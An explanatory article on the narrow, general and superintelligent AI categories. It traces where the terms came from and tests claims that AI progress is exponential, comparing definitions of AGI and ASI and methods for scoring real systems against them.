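# Narrow, general and superintelligent AI, and whether their progress is exponential and self-reinforcing

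## The three categories and the claim about their growth

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often sort it into three categories by comparing a system's abilities with a person's. Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) performs only one task or a few related ones, however well it does them. For example, AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beats champions but does nothing else. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ on which people and which tasks. A single system that could run a factory, fly an aircraft and plan a military campaign would be an example, but people disagree over whether anything built so far qualifies. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) far exceeds people across virtually all cognitive tasks. It has no accepted example, and the usual illustration is a hypothetical machine that outperforms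 every specialist in every field, including the engineers who built it.

People who use the three categories often claim that chips, cloud computing (computing power rented over a network) and big data reinforce one another, so AI advances exponentially rather than linearly and passes from narrow to general to superintelligent. The categories and the growth claim have separate histories.

### Where the words come from

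The British statistician I. J. Good described the top category before anyone had named the other two. Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and then, for a small further percentage, one at the level of "the baby Newton". They could teach this machine its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one, at which point he expected an "explosive development in science". His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is such an activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Current definitions of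 ASI have the same breadth, but Good's argument for growth does not rely on big data or cloud computing.

Narrow and general AI are sometimes called "weak" and "strong" AI, terms that originally meant something else. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle gave the name "strong AI" to the thesis that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind, and "weak AI" to the view that computers are useful tools for studying minds. Later writers used the terms to describe breadth of ability. *The Third Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Miailhe and Hodes, 2017), for instance, uses "weak" to mean narrow and "strong" to mean general. A system that did everything a person can do would be strong AI in this later sense, but it might not have a mind, as Searle's definition requires.

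In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Goertzel recalls that the futurist Ray Kurzweil avoided the word "weak" by contrasting "strong AI" with "narrow AI", as he did in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Goertzel liked neither this pair nor "strong" and "weak". He found it insulting to the makers of existing programs to call their work weak, and Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was strong at chess.

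The term "artificial general intelligence" was coined twice, independently. Gubrud (1997) used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on how molecular manufacturing and advanced AI might upset the military balance between states. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace people in nearly any industrial or military operation. He added that they need not be conscious, so his term differs from Searle's. The second coinage came from an e-mail exchange about a book that Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing under the provisional title "Real AI". Goertzel asked friends for a less controversial title, and Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence".

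The participants date that exchange differently. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates the suggestion to 2001 and the book to 2007. Goertzel remembers "2002 or so" and 2005. Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence*, a history of the field, also dates the start of the editors' work to 2001, which favours the DeepMind dates. Goertzel's reservation about the name matters more than its date. He wrote that no real-world intelligence is totally general and that some systems merely have more generality than others, which makes it difficult to assign a system to one of the three categories.

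"Superintelligence" became the standard word for the top category largely through the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used it in a 1998 paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The blogger Tim Urban presented all three categories as successive levels in a long essay for a general audience, *The artificial intelligence revolution*, published on 22 January 2015. Santa Cruz Works' *AI News* quotes his definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", which is Bostrom's wording.

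Guan's *Wait But Why* (2015), on the website of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with AI risk, recommended the essay to lay readers. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, later recorded an audio version. Popular explainers still use the three categories. SlashGear's *How Close Are We To AI Superintelligence?*, for example, classes all current AI, from chatbots to self-driving cars, as narrow.

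TechTalks' *The truth about the AI alphabet soup (ANI, AGI, ASI)* (2022) complained that the three labels hurt communication and warned technical leaders against "false continuums". The complaint has some force against Urban's version, in which each narrow advance "quietly adds another brick onto the road to AGI and ASI". Naming three levels of ability does not show that one leads to the next, or that advances in narrow systems bring the other two closer. Those claims need their own evidence.

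### Where the growth claim comes from

The idea that technological progress accelerates predates any explanation based on chips and data. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quotes an account of a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann about the "ever accelerating progress of technology". Kurzweil turned the idea into a general rule, the Law of Accelerating Returns, and added dated predictions. Urban opened his essay with that law.

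The explanation by chips and data began as an answer to a smaller question, why AI had revived after decades of disappointment. In an article that History of Information's *Three Breakthroughs that Finally Unleased AI on the World* dates to 27 October 2014, *Wired* co-founder Kevin Kelly credited three breakthroughs: cheap parallel computation, big data and better algorithms. Kelly (2016) repeated the account in his book *The Inevitable*, where he explained how each one helped.

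A neural network, a program built from many simple connected units, needs many calculations done at once. Ordinary processors did them one after another, while graphics processing units (GPUs), which chip makers had devised for video games, did them in parallel. By 2005 mass production had made GPUs cheap, and in 2009 Andrew Ng and a team at Stanford realised that GPUs could run neural networks. A cluster of GPUs did in a day what had taken traditional processors several weeks for a network with 100 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns). Search histories, web cookies and Wikipedia supplied examples for networks to learn from, and Geoff Hinton's 2006 work on networks with many layers supplied a better way of learning from them.

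Kelly described three trends arriving together, which he called a "perfect storm" and a "convergence". In his account, GPUs sped up the algorithms and data gave them material, but gamers paid for the GPU, and he did not write that better algorithms made chips cheaper or that cheaper chips produced more data. He concluded that AI "will keep improving" for as long as the three trends continue, but he did not claim exponential progress. He also did not expect superintelligence. Wladawsky-Berger (2014), in a commentary on the article, quotes him dismissing "a Singularitan rapture of superintelligence" and predicting that, for the next ten years, 99 percent of the AI people met would be specialists.

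Miailhe and Hodes attribute the revival to big data, machine learning and "cloud super-computing". In their account, computing power doubles about every two years at constant cost (Moore's law), which made smartphones and connected devices possible. Internet protocols, together with software that lets one physical machine do the work of several, then put supercomputing on the cloud. This let algorithms process an exponentially growing flow of data, and machine learning, an old branch of computer science, flourished. Each step enables the next, but none feeds back into an earlier one. Miailhe and Hodes use the word "exponential" for computing power and for data. They use it once more for ASI, "a self-recursive AI improving exponentially", but they call that scenario hotly contested and exclude both AGI and ASI from the rest of their analysis.

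"Chips, cloud and data" therefore combines two lists but omits learning algorithms, which, like data, appear in both. The choice of three causes is also arbitrary. Bergman had counted eight in *Eight Massive Trends are Waking AI from Its Dark Winters* in June 2014, some months before Kelly's article.

Two details in Miailhe and Hodes suggest that AI progress reinforces itself, although they don't describe a feedback loop. Google had begun to design its own AI processor, the Tensor Processing Unit, so demand for AI was influencing chip design. Facebook was improving its image recognition with the nearly ten billion images that its users published every day, so a popular product was collecting the data that would improve it.

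Kelly had described a loop of this second sort years before the *Wired* article, in a 2009 essay for the online magazine Edge. He wrote that the web learns more as more people use it, and that more people use it as it learns more. He also wrote that greater smartness earns money, which pays for more smartness, and he placed the web on an "increasing-returns curve". This is a claim of reinforcement, but the loop joins users, data and revenue, and his evidence was the "snowballing success of Google".

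Urban describes a different feedback loop, in a passage Kottke reproduces in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention* (2015). A system as clever as a village idiot works on its own intelligence, reaches Einstein's level, and from there makes bigger leaps. This retells Good's argument, which Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), reads as a claim about growth rates when a mind reinvests its abilities in improving itself. The loop needs a machine that can already do AI research, so it cannot explain growth in the years before such a machine exists.

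### Four shapes of growth

"Exponentially and not linearly" offers a choice of two shapes, and at least four are in play.

Linear growth adds a constant amount in each period. Exponential growth adds a constant percentage, so the doubling time stays the same. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, is growth of about 41 percent a year. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. In the simplest equation for it, the percentage growth rate is proportional to the quantity's current size. The quantity then reaches infinity at a finite date, so in practice the equation must stop holding before then. An S-curve looks exponential at first and levels off as it nears a ceiling.

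The four quantities in the table all start at 10 and reach 110 after ten periods. Their formulas, where *t* is the number of periods, are 10 + 10*t* (linear), 10 × 1.271^*t* (exponential), 110 / (11 − *t*) (hyperbolic) and 120 / (1 + 11 × 0.619^*t*) (S-curve, with a ceiling of 120).

| Period | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 13 | 11 | 15 |
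| 2 | 30 | 16 | 12 | 23 |
| 3 | 40 | 21 | 14 | 33 |
| 4 | 50 | 26 | 16 | 46 |
| 5 | 60 | 33 | 18 | 60 |
| 6 | 70 | 42 | 22 | 74 |
| 7 | 80 | 54 | 28 | 87 |
| 8 | 90 | 68 | 37 | 97 |
| 9 | 100 | 87 | 55 | 105 |
| 10 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 11 | 120 | 140 | no finite value | 114 |

The first value and the value at period 10 are not enough to tell the four quantities apart, yet their forecasts for the next period are very different. Halfway through, the linear quantity is well ahead of the exponential one, so exponential growth is not necessarily fast. The exponential quantity doubles every 2.9 periods throughout. The hyperbolic one takes 5.5 periods to get from 10 to 20, then 2.75 to reach 40, then less than 1.4 to reach 80. The S-curve grows by about half in each of the first two periods and by only 5 percent in the tenth.

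Popular writing tends to call all upward-bending curves exponential. Urban illustrates accelerating progress by asking how far into the future a person would have to travel to die of shock. His answers are over 100,000 years for a hunter-gatherer, about 12,000 years for an early farmer, and a couple of hundred years for someone from 1750. If a fatal shock requires progress to multiply by the same factor each time, exponential growth would make the three intervals equal. If it requires the same absolute amount of progress each time, exponential growth would make the intervals shrink, but the last would still be more than half as long as the second. Urban's last interval is roughly a fiftieth of the second, so his thought experiment describes something closer to hyperbolic growth.

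### Four claims in one

The growth claim joins four statements that can be true or false separately:

1. The inputs (chips, cloud capacity and data) grow exponentially.
2. The inputs reinforce one another.
3. AI's capability grows in step with the inputs.
4. This growth carries AI from narrow to general to superintelligent.

The claim that the inputs grow exponentially can be tested by measuring whether their doubling time holds steady rather than lengthening. Miailhe and Hodes cite Moore's law for computing power and a compound growth rate of more than 50 percent a year since 2010 for data.

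The claim that the inputs reinforce each other requires evidence that they cause each other's growth. Two quantities can each grow exponentially for unrelated reasons. In Kelly's account, gamers drove the growth of GPUs and internet users drove the growth of web data. Reinforcement can even conflict with the claim of exponential growth, because strong enough reinforcement would shorten the doubling times and make the inputs grow faster than exponentially.

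Whether capability grows as fast as the inputs depends on how much capability each increase in inputs produces. Wladawsky-Berger writes that more data, more powerful computers and more sophisticated algorithms gave better results, but this doesn't establish the rate of improvement. If every doubling of the inputs produced the same fixed gain in capability, exponential growth in inputs would produce linear progress. Correct measurements of the growth of chips and data would then not show that AI capability was growing exponentially.

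Moving from narrow to general AI means handling a wider range of tasks, which the other three statements do not mention. Chess programs kept improving after Deep Blue but still played only chess. Kelly expected AI to keep improving but foresaw a world of specialized systems, while Good's argument for superintelligence did not rely on data or cloud computing. In a talk reported by Knowledge at Wharton, Urban said that many experts expect ASI soon after AGI. Even if they are right, that concerns only the step from general AI to superintelligence. Showing progress from narrow to general AI requires evidence that systems are learning new kinds of task, rather than scoring better on the old ones.

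## Deciding what "narrow", "general" and "superintelligent" mean

Whether AI is moving from narrow to general depends on how those terms are defined, and small changes in wording can greatly change forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. For the full automation of labour, which requires that the machines also be in use, the median date was 2116, 69 years later. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report this gap in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted and people checked. The review treats AGI as a family of related concepts with no single threshold.

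Anyone who uses these labels has to decide whether they describe the range of tasks a system can do or how well it does them, and whether to count its ability to learn or only its current skills. They also have to decide which people to compare the system with, and whether it must act alone, have a body or be conscious to qualify.

### Breadth and performance

"Narrow" describes how many things a system can do, while "superintelligent" mostly describes how well it does them. People use "general" for both. According to AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, some call DeepMind's model Gato an AGI because it performs many tasks with one network. The more common usage also requires at least human-level competence.

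Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated performance from generality in their 2023 Levels of AGI framework. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes their definition alongside rival ones. Performance is how a system compares with people on a given task, and generality is "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold".

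The grid below combines two summaries of the framework, one from *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) and one from *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024). Its examples show where systems stood in 2023 and 2024.

| Performance | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging: like an unskilled person | Emerging narrow AI | Emerging AGI: language models such as ChatGPT and Bard |
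| 2. Competent: 50th percentile of skilled adults | Competent narrow AI | Competent AGI: no example |
| 3. Expert: 90th percentile | Expert narrow AI | Expert AGI: no example |
| 4. Virtuoso: 99th percentile | Virtuoso narrow AI: Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Virtuoso AGI: no example |
| 5. Superhuman: better than everyone | Superhuman narrow AI: AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | ASI: no example |

ANI fills the whole left-hand column of the table, AGI in the sense of matching people starts in the second row on the right, and ASI is the bottom right-hand cell. The three categories don't lie along one line, because going from narrow to general means crossing to the other column, while going from AGI to ASI means moving down. A stronger version of the chess program Stockfish would still be in the left-hand column.

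Definitions of generality also need a rule for combining tasks. Suppose a system beats 99 percent of skilled adults on 60 percent of tasks and loses to nearly all of them on the rest. It could count as Competent AGI because it reaches the skilled adult median on most tasks, but a definition that requires virtually all tasks would exclude it. AISafety.info expects similar unevenness in practice, with AI becoming vastly superhuman at some important tasks before it reaches human level at all of them.

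This may explain why two accounts of the framework place language models differently. *The Rise and Fall of $G$ in AGI* (2026) reports that Morris and colleagues placed current systems at "Competent" narrow AI, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report the level as "Emerging AGI". Both placements can be correct for the same model if one is based on a few chosen tasks and the other on a wide range. DeepMind's later framework, by Burnell and colleagues, starts from the cognitive abilities that an AGI should share with people.

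### Skill and the ability to learn

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) distinguishes intelligence from skill, and describes intelligence as the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows. If someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers had reworked it. Legg and Hutter also ask whether a young child, who adapts quickly but makes mistakes that an adult knows how to avoid, is as intelligent as the adult. In their view, solving a hard problem immediately shows experience, while solving it with unlimited time may only require trying every possibility.

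In a related argument, summarised in *The Rise and Fall of $G$ in AGI*, the AI researcher François Chollet says that benchmarks, the standard tests developers run on their models, measure skill. He says that developers can produce skill with enough training data, without producing any general ability to reason. If he is right, a model with high scores on many tests would meet a definition based on skill but might not meet one based on learning.

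A definition based on learning also changes what to test. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, that a trained language model is the product of a learning process. To compare it with an ideal learner, one should score the model's architecture and training algorithm as one system over its whole lifetime.

Goertzel and Pennachin, whose book brought the term AGI into print, required a general system to handle many kinds of complex problem in many different settings, and to learn how to deal with problems unknown when it was built. They also required some self-understanding and autonomous self-control, but they did not set human performance as a standard. Morris and colleagues likewise include learning new skills among the abilities of a general system. A program that could do every task in today's office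 job descriptions but could not learn a new one would fail both definitions, though it might meet a definition based only on the work it can do now.

### Which people to compare with

Definitions of AGI differ widely in which people they compare the machine with. Sarma and colleagues list one that requires a machine to do most human professions as well as a typical person, one that compares it with a well-educated adult, and one that compares it with the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* includes a definition under which AI must beat the smartest humans at all cognitive skills, which most writers would call superintelligence.

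Under OpenAI's Charter, AGI means systems that act with a high degree of autonomy and do better than humans at "most economically valuable work". The Charter does not specify which humans. Sarma and colleagues add that it leaves open which tasks qualify and how many count as "most".

Genewein and colleagues define AGI as roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks and equate this with Competent AGI in the grid above. But Competent AGI has to match the median *skilled* adult. If "skilled" means people who practise the task, this is a much higher standard in specialised work. A system that can't translate Hungarian or read a brain scan could still match the median adult on those tasks, but not the median translator or radiologist.

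Defining superintelligence also requires choosing whether to compare a system with individuals or with organisations. Bostrom's 2014 definition, quoted in *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2023), requires a superintelligence to be far better than humans at thinking in virtually all domains of interest. He also described systems such as Deep Blue as "domain-specific" superintelligences, but the three-part scheme classes them as narrow.

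Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three ways a system could surpass people. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. A machine that thought like a competent engineer, but a thousand times faster, would finish three years' work in about a day, though it might never have an idea that such an engineer couldn't have.

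Genewein and colleagues set a higher threshold for ASI, requiring it to outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. They give the example of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. If the group had 20,000 members, ASI would have about a year to surpass 200,000 person-years of work. It could consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so it might meet this threshold through speed and numbers as well as quality.

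Under this definition, a machine that outdid every individual scientist but not a whole research field would not count as ASI. It would count in Morris and colleagues' grid if it were equally good at everything else. Genewein and colleagues also concede that a system that only reached expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, but they place it between their AGI and their ASI.

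### Autonomy, physical action and consciousness

OpenAI's Charter includes autonomy in its definition of AGI. Sarma and colleagues use a similar definition but leave out autonomy. They note that a system could excel in many domains without independently pursuing goals in the way that raises safety concerns.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings of four systems show that autonomy and generality vary separately. On scales from one to five, they rate Waymo's self-driving car at four for autonomy and two for generality, because it needs little supervision but only drives. ChatGPT-3.5 gets two for autonomy and three for generality. It handles information, advice and translation, but a person has to start each task and check the result. Autonomy also depends on how people deploy a system, since the same model can do more without guidance if it has access to software tools.

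Definitions also differ on whether general AI must be able to do physical work. Morris and colleagues define it by a wide range of non-physical tasks. Definitions based on most human professions or most economically valuable work have no such limit, so they may include plumbing and nursing. If robots improve more slowly than software, AGI would arrive later under these broader definitions.

Whether a system is AGI depends on what it can do, not on whether it is conscious. Searle's term "strong AI" concerns whether a program has a mind. A machine could therefore be AGI without having a mind, and a program that truly had the mind of a two-year-old would confirm the strong AI thesis without being AGI.

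Performance tests cannot settle Searle's question. He and the philosopher Ned Block argued that a machine could seem intelligent without being so, perhaps by looking up its answers in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter grant that such a machine is logically possible, though the table would probably be too large to build. But they do not care whether a system's internal workings seem intelligent, provided it performs well in a wide range of environments. Bostrom also leaves consciousness out of his definition of superintelligence, though he notes that it might matter greatly for some moral questions. Someone who only has to classify a system can ignore consciousness too.

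The table sets the main definitions side by side.

| Definition | Tasks | Compared with | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel and Pennachin: AGI | A variety of complex problems | No one in particular | Learning, self-understanding, self-control |
| OpenAI's Charter: AGI | Most economically valuable work | Unspecified humans | High autonomy |
| Morris and colleagues: Competent AGI | A wide range of non-physical tasks | The median skilled adult | Learning new skills |
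| Genewein and colleagues: AGI | Most cognitive tasks | The median person | None |
| Morris and colleagues: ASI | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Every individual | Learning new skills |
| Bostrom: superintelligence | Virtually all domains of interest | Humans in general | None |
| Genewein and colleagues: ASI | Virtually all human tasks and domains | Large groups of experts | Much less time |

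### A measure without a human standard

Legg and Hutter tried to define intelligence without comparing machines with people. They condensed ten definitions, mostly from psychologists, into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then expressed that definition mathematically.

In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but each environment has its own rules for what earns a reward. In one example, the environment tosses two coins per round and rewards the agent for correctly guessing the number of heads. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are heavily biased, an agent that learns will detect the bias and change its guess.

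The measure adds up the agent's results over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence, a single number.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose rules a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
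- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
- Σ is the instruction to add up the weighted results.

An environment's weight is 1/1,024 if its description is 10 bits long and about one in a million if it is 20 bits long. Agents therefore score well mainly by succeeding in many simple environments. Deep Blue does extremely well at chess but badly elsewhere, and chess is complex enough to have a small weight. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue would score lower than a crude learner that tracks which actions brought reward after each observation, repeats the best one nine times in ten, and otherwise acts at random.

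The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure. Legg and Hutter's partial answer is that there are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. This shows that some environments must count for more than others, but not that the simple ones should. The choice of reference computer can also change how agents rank, and Legg and Hutter had no elegant solution to this problem.

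No computer can calculate the measure exactly, because no program can work out K(μ) for every environment. Finding the shortest program that describes an environment requires ruling out all the shorter ones, but some of those run forever, and no general method can identify which. Any program found to describe the environment therefore gives only an upper limit on K(μ).

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the true value but never reach it. Legg and Hutter had suggested approximating it by generating random programs, using them as test environments and weighting the results by program length. Such a test would sample only finitely many environments.

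The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical ideal that Hutter had defined earlier and that no computer can run. Genewein and colleagues place it at the top of a continuum, with ASI below it and AGI lower still, but give no score for either. Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score, since the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses and might score no higher than some learning algorithms. The measure can rank agents in principle, but it cannot show which of them count as AGI.

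### Objections to the three categories

Goertzel's reservation, that real systems have only more or less generality, suggests that a line between narrow and general is artificial. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel replace it with five levels above zero:

1. The system masters a single task and cannot transfer its ability even to closely related ones. AlphaGo is their example.
2. It masters a closely related set of tasks, such as board games or the tasks involved in driving.
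3. It works across several domains that call for different cognitive abilities, as ChatGPT-3.5 does.
4. It works across the majority of human cognitive domains.
5. It can do the entire range of human cognitive tasks.

The finer scale is meant to help with governance, because a specialised system is unlikely to cause trouble across many sectors, whereas a more general one can carry risks from one sector to another. AISafety.info describes a different scale, proposed by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, based on how long a task takes a person. A "1-second AGI" can do most of what people can do in a second, and a "1-month AGI" can do tasks such as developing a new app.

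A category can be useful even if its boundary is arbitrary. Genewein and colleagues accept that intelligence is a continuum and argue that they need no exact thresholds as long as AGI and ASI are far apart. That is enough for discussing routes from one to the other, but someone who has to decide whether a particular system has reached AGI or ASI needs a scale with stated levels.

However, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale is too imprecise to replace a performance standard. They describe levels in terms of "mastery" and operating "successfully" without specifying how good a system must be. They put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using software tools, at the same level as ChatGPT-3.5, although they describe Claude as capable of more advanced tasks.

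Kriuk (2026), in the self-published book *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, objects that the scheme omits a stage between narrow and general AI. He calls systems at this stage adaptive: they perform competitively across a diverse range of tasks without hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose instead of letting the system derive them from data. He distinguishes four stages. Narrow systems have many hyperparameters, automated systems tune them with further algorithms that have hyperparameters of their own, adaptive systems have none, and general systems also form their own goals. Kriuk acknowledges that no system yet meets his definition of adaptive.

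Kriuk agrees that larger models cover many kinds of tasks, but he thinks that scale alone produces only broader narrow intelligence. He argues that people still have to write the prompts and adjust the training for each new use, and that a model cannot alter its own structure. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, remains a transformer even when a simple decision tree would suit the problem better.

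Kriuk is right that "narrow" and "general" leave out systems that are broad but uneven. But the grid of Morris and colleagues already has a cell for them, called Emerging AGI, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's third level covers them too. Kriuk's stage instead measures how much human preparation a system needs.

His definition is also less exact than he claims. He calls it countable, but he does not specify how well a system must perform to be "competitive" or how varied the tasks must be. He also counts the choice of a prompt as a hyperparameter, and by that rule an employee who needs a briefing before a new task would not be fully adaptive.

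A third objection is that the human standard rises as people acquire better tools and education. Genewein and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, people could match ASI on any task by building an ASI and letting it do the work. They therefore limit their hypothetical experts to the technology of 2010. They also considered defining ASI as a system that performs equally well with or without help from a large group of people. They rejected this partly because AI might greatly increase what people can do, which would make the standard much harder to meet.

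Fixing the year stops the standard from moving, but nobody can now put tens of thousands of experts to work for a decade with 2010 equipment. An assessor would have to estimate their results from what research fields and large companies have achieved.

The definition of AGI still has this problem, because Genewein and colleagues refer to the median performance of today's humans without saying which tools those humans may use. If people may use a chatbot, a new model has to beat a person using the previous one. If they may not, the test underrates what they can do in ordinary work. An assessor can avoid the ambiguity by specifying a date and the permitted tools in the definition, for example "the median adult of 2020 with a web browser".

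## Placing a real system in one of the categories

People can agree on everything a system can do and still disagree on whether it is AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) took the claim that current models are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tested it against several kinds of definition. The claim held only under definitions that count task performance. It failed under those based on levels of ability, a psychological test profile or efficiency of learning. It could not be settled under definitions based on economic value, which require evidence that the systems replace workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so some of these verdicts may no longer hold.

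### Six steps

1. Name the definition, including the people, tasks and conditions it refers to.
2. Decide whether to judge the model alone or together with its tools, instructions and stored notes. Burnell and colleagues recommend judging the whole system, because developers often don't disclose its parts and a test of the bare model would not show how the product performs. The drawback is that a model then seems more intelligent whenever someone writes better software around it, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator.
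3. Choose tasks the system has not seen. Developers sometimes train on material close to the tests, which raises scores more than ability. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, recommend rewording the questions or using similar ones. Burnell and colleagues prefer private tests that an independent party has checked.
4. Obtain human scores on the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. If the system may search the web during a history quiz, the people must be allowed to as well, though the quiz then measures searching rather than memory.
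5. Draw a profile with a separate score for each ability. Current systems have jagged profiles, with some abilities far above human level and others far below, and an average hides both. Results also vary when a system repeats a task, so the scores need margins of error.
6. Apply the threshold, including the definition's rule for how many tasks must reach it.

Two published designs carry out these steps in different ways.

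### A percentage score for AGI

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten broad abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of statistical work on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

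| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Give the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
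| Long-term memory storage | Recall the topic of yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two rhythms match | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly pick the larger of 5.11 and 5.9 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each ability splits into narrower skills, each worth a set number of points. In on-the-spot reasoning, deduction is worth two points, induction four, working out what another person believes two, planning one and adaptation one. The adaptation task is a card-sorting game in which the player is told only "right" or "wrong" and has to work out the rule. GPT-5 scored zero on this game and got half the points for induction.

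Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. GPT-5's scores were also very uneven, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. A system with no long-term memory could score 90 percent and still be badly impaired, so Hendrycks and colleagues advise reporting the whole profile along with the total. They also concede that the ten abilities could reasonably be weighted differently.

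Developers can partly compensate for a model's weak abilities with its strong ones. They give it long records of its earlier work in place of memory, or let it search the web so that it invents fewer facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that long records take a lot of computation and fail on tasks that last days or weeks. Burnell and colleagues judge how well a system keeps track of information, regardless of how it does so. An assistant that kept excellent notes might therefore do well on memory under Burnell and colleagues' framework but still have a defective memory according to Hendrycks and colleagues.

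The score has no fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a model by hand with the best tests available at the time, which protects the score from developers who train on a particular dataset. But two graders can reach different totals. It is also unclear what a typical graduate would score. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 percent represents someone who has mastered all the tested abilities, which is more than having a degree. Burnell and colleagues criticise existing tests for lacking robust comparisons with people.

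In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. They had written in October 2025 that a score of 100 percent was unlikely within a year. Without a newer score, it is hard to tell how far later models have closed the 43-point gap between GPT-5 and 100 percent.

### A percentile for each ability

Burnell and colleagues' framework, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, has ten faculties as well, but not the same ten. Eight are basic:

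- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and switching between approaches

The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Speed makes up a tenth of the AGI Score, but Burnell and colleagues don't count it as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They would measure it separately.

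The assessor gives the same tasks to the system and to a large sample of adults. The sample should be representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school diploma in the United States), because real-world tasks call on knowledge that people usually gain through schooling. The assessor then calculates the share of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. A system that did better than 700 of 1,000 adults on reasoning would be at the 70th percentile for that faculty.

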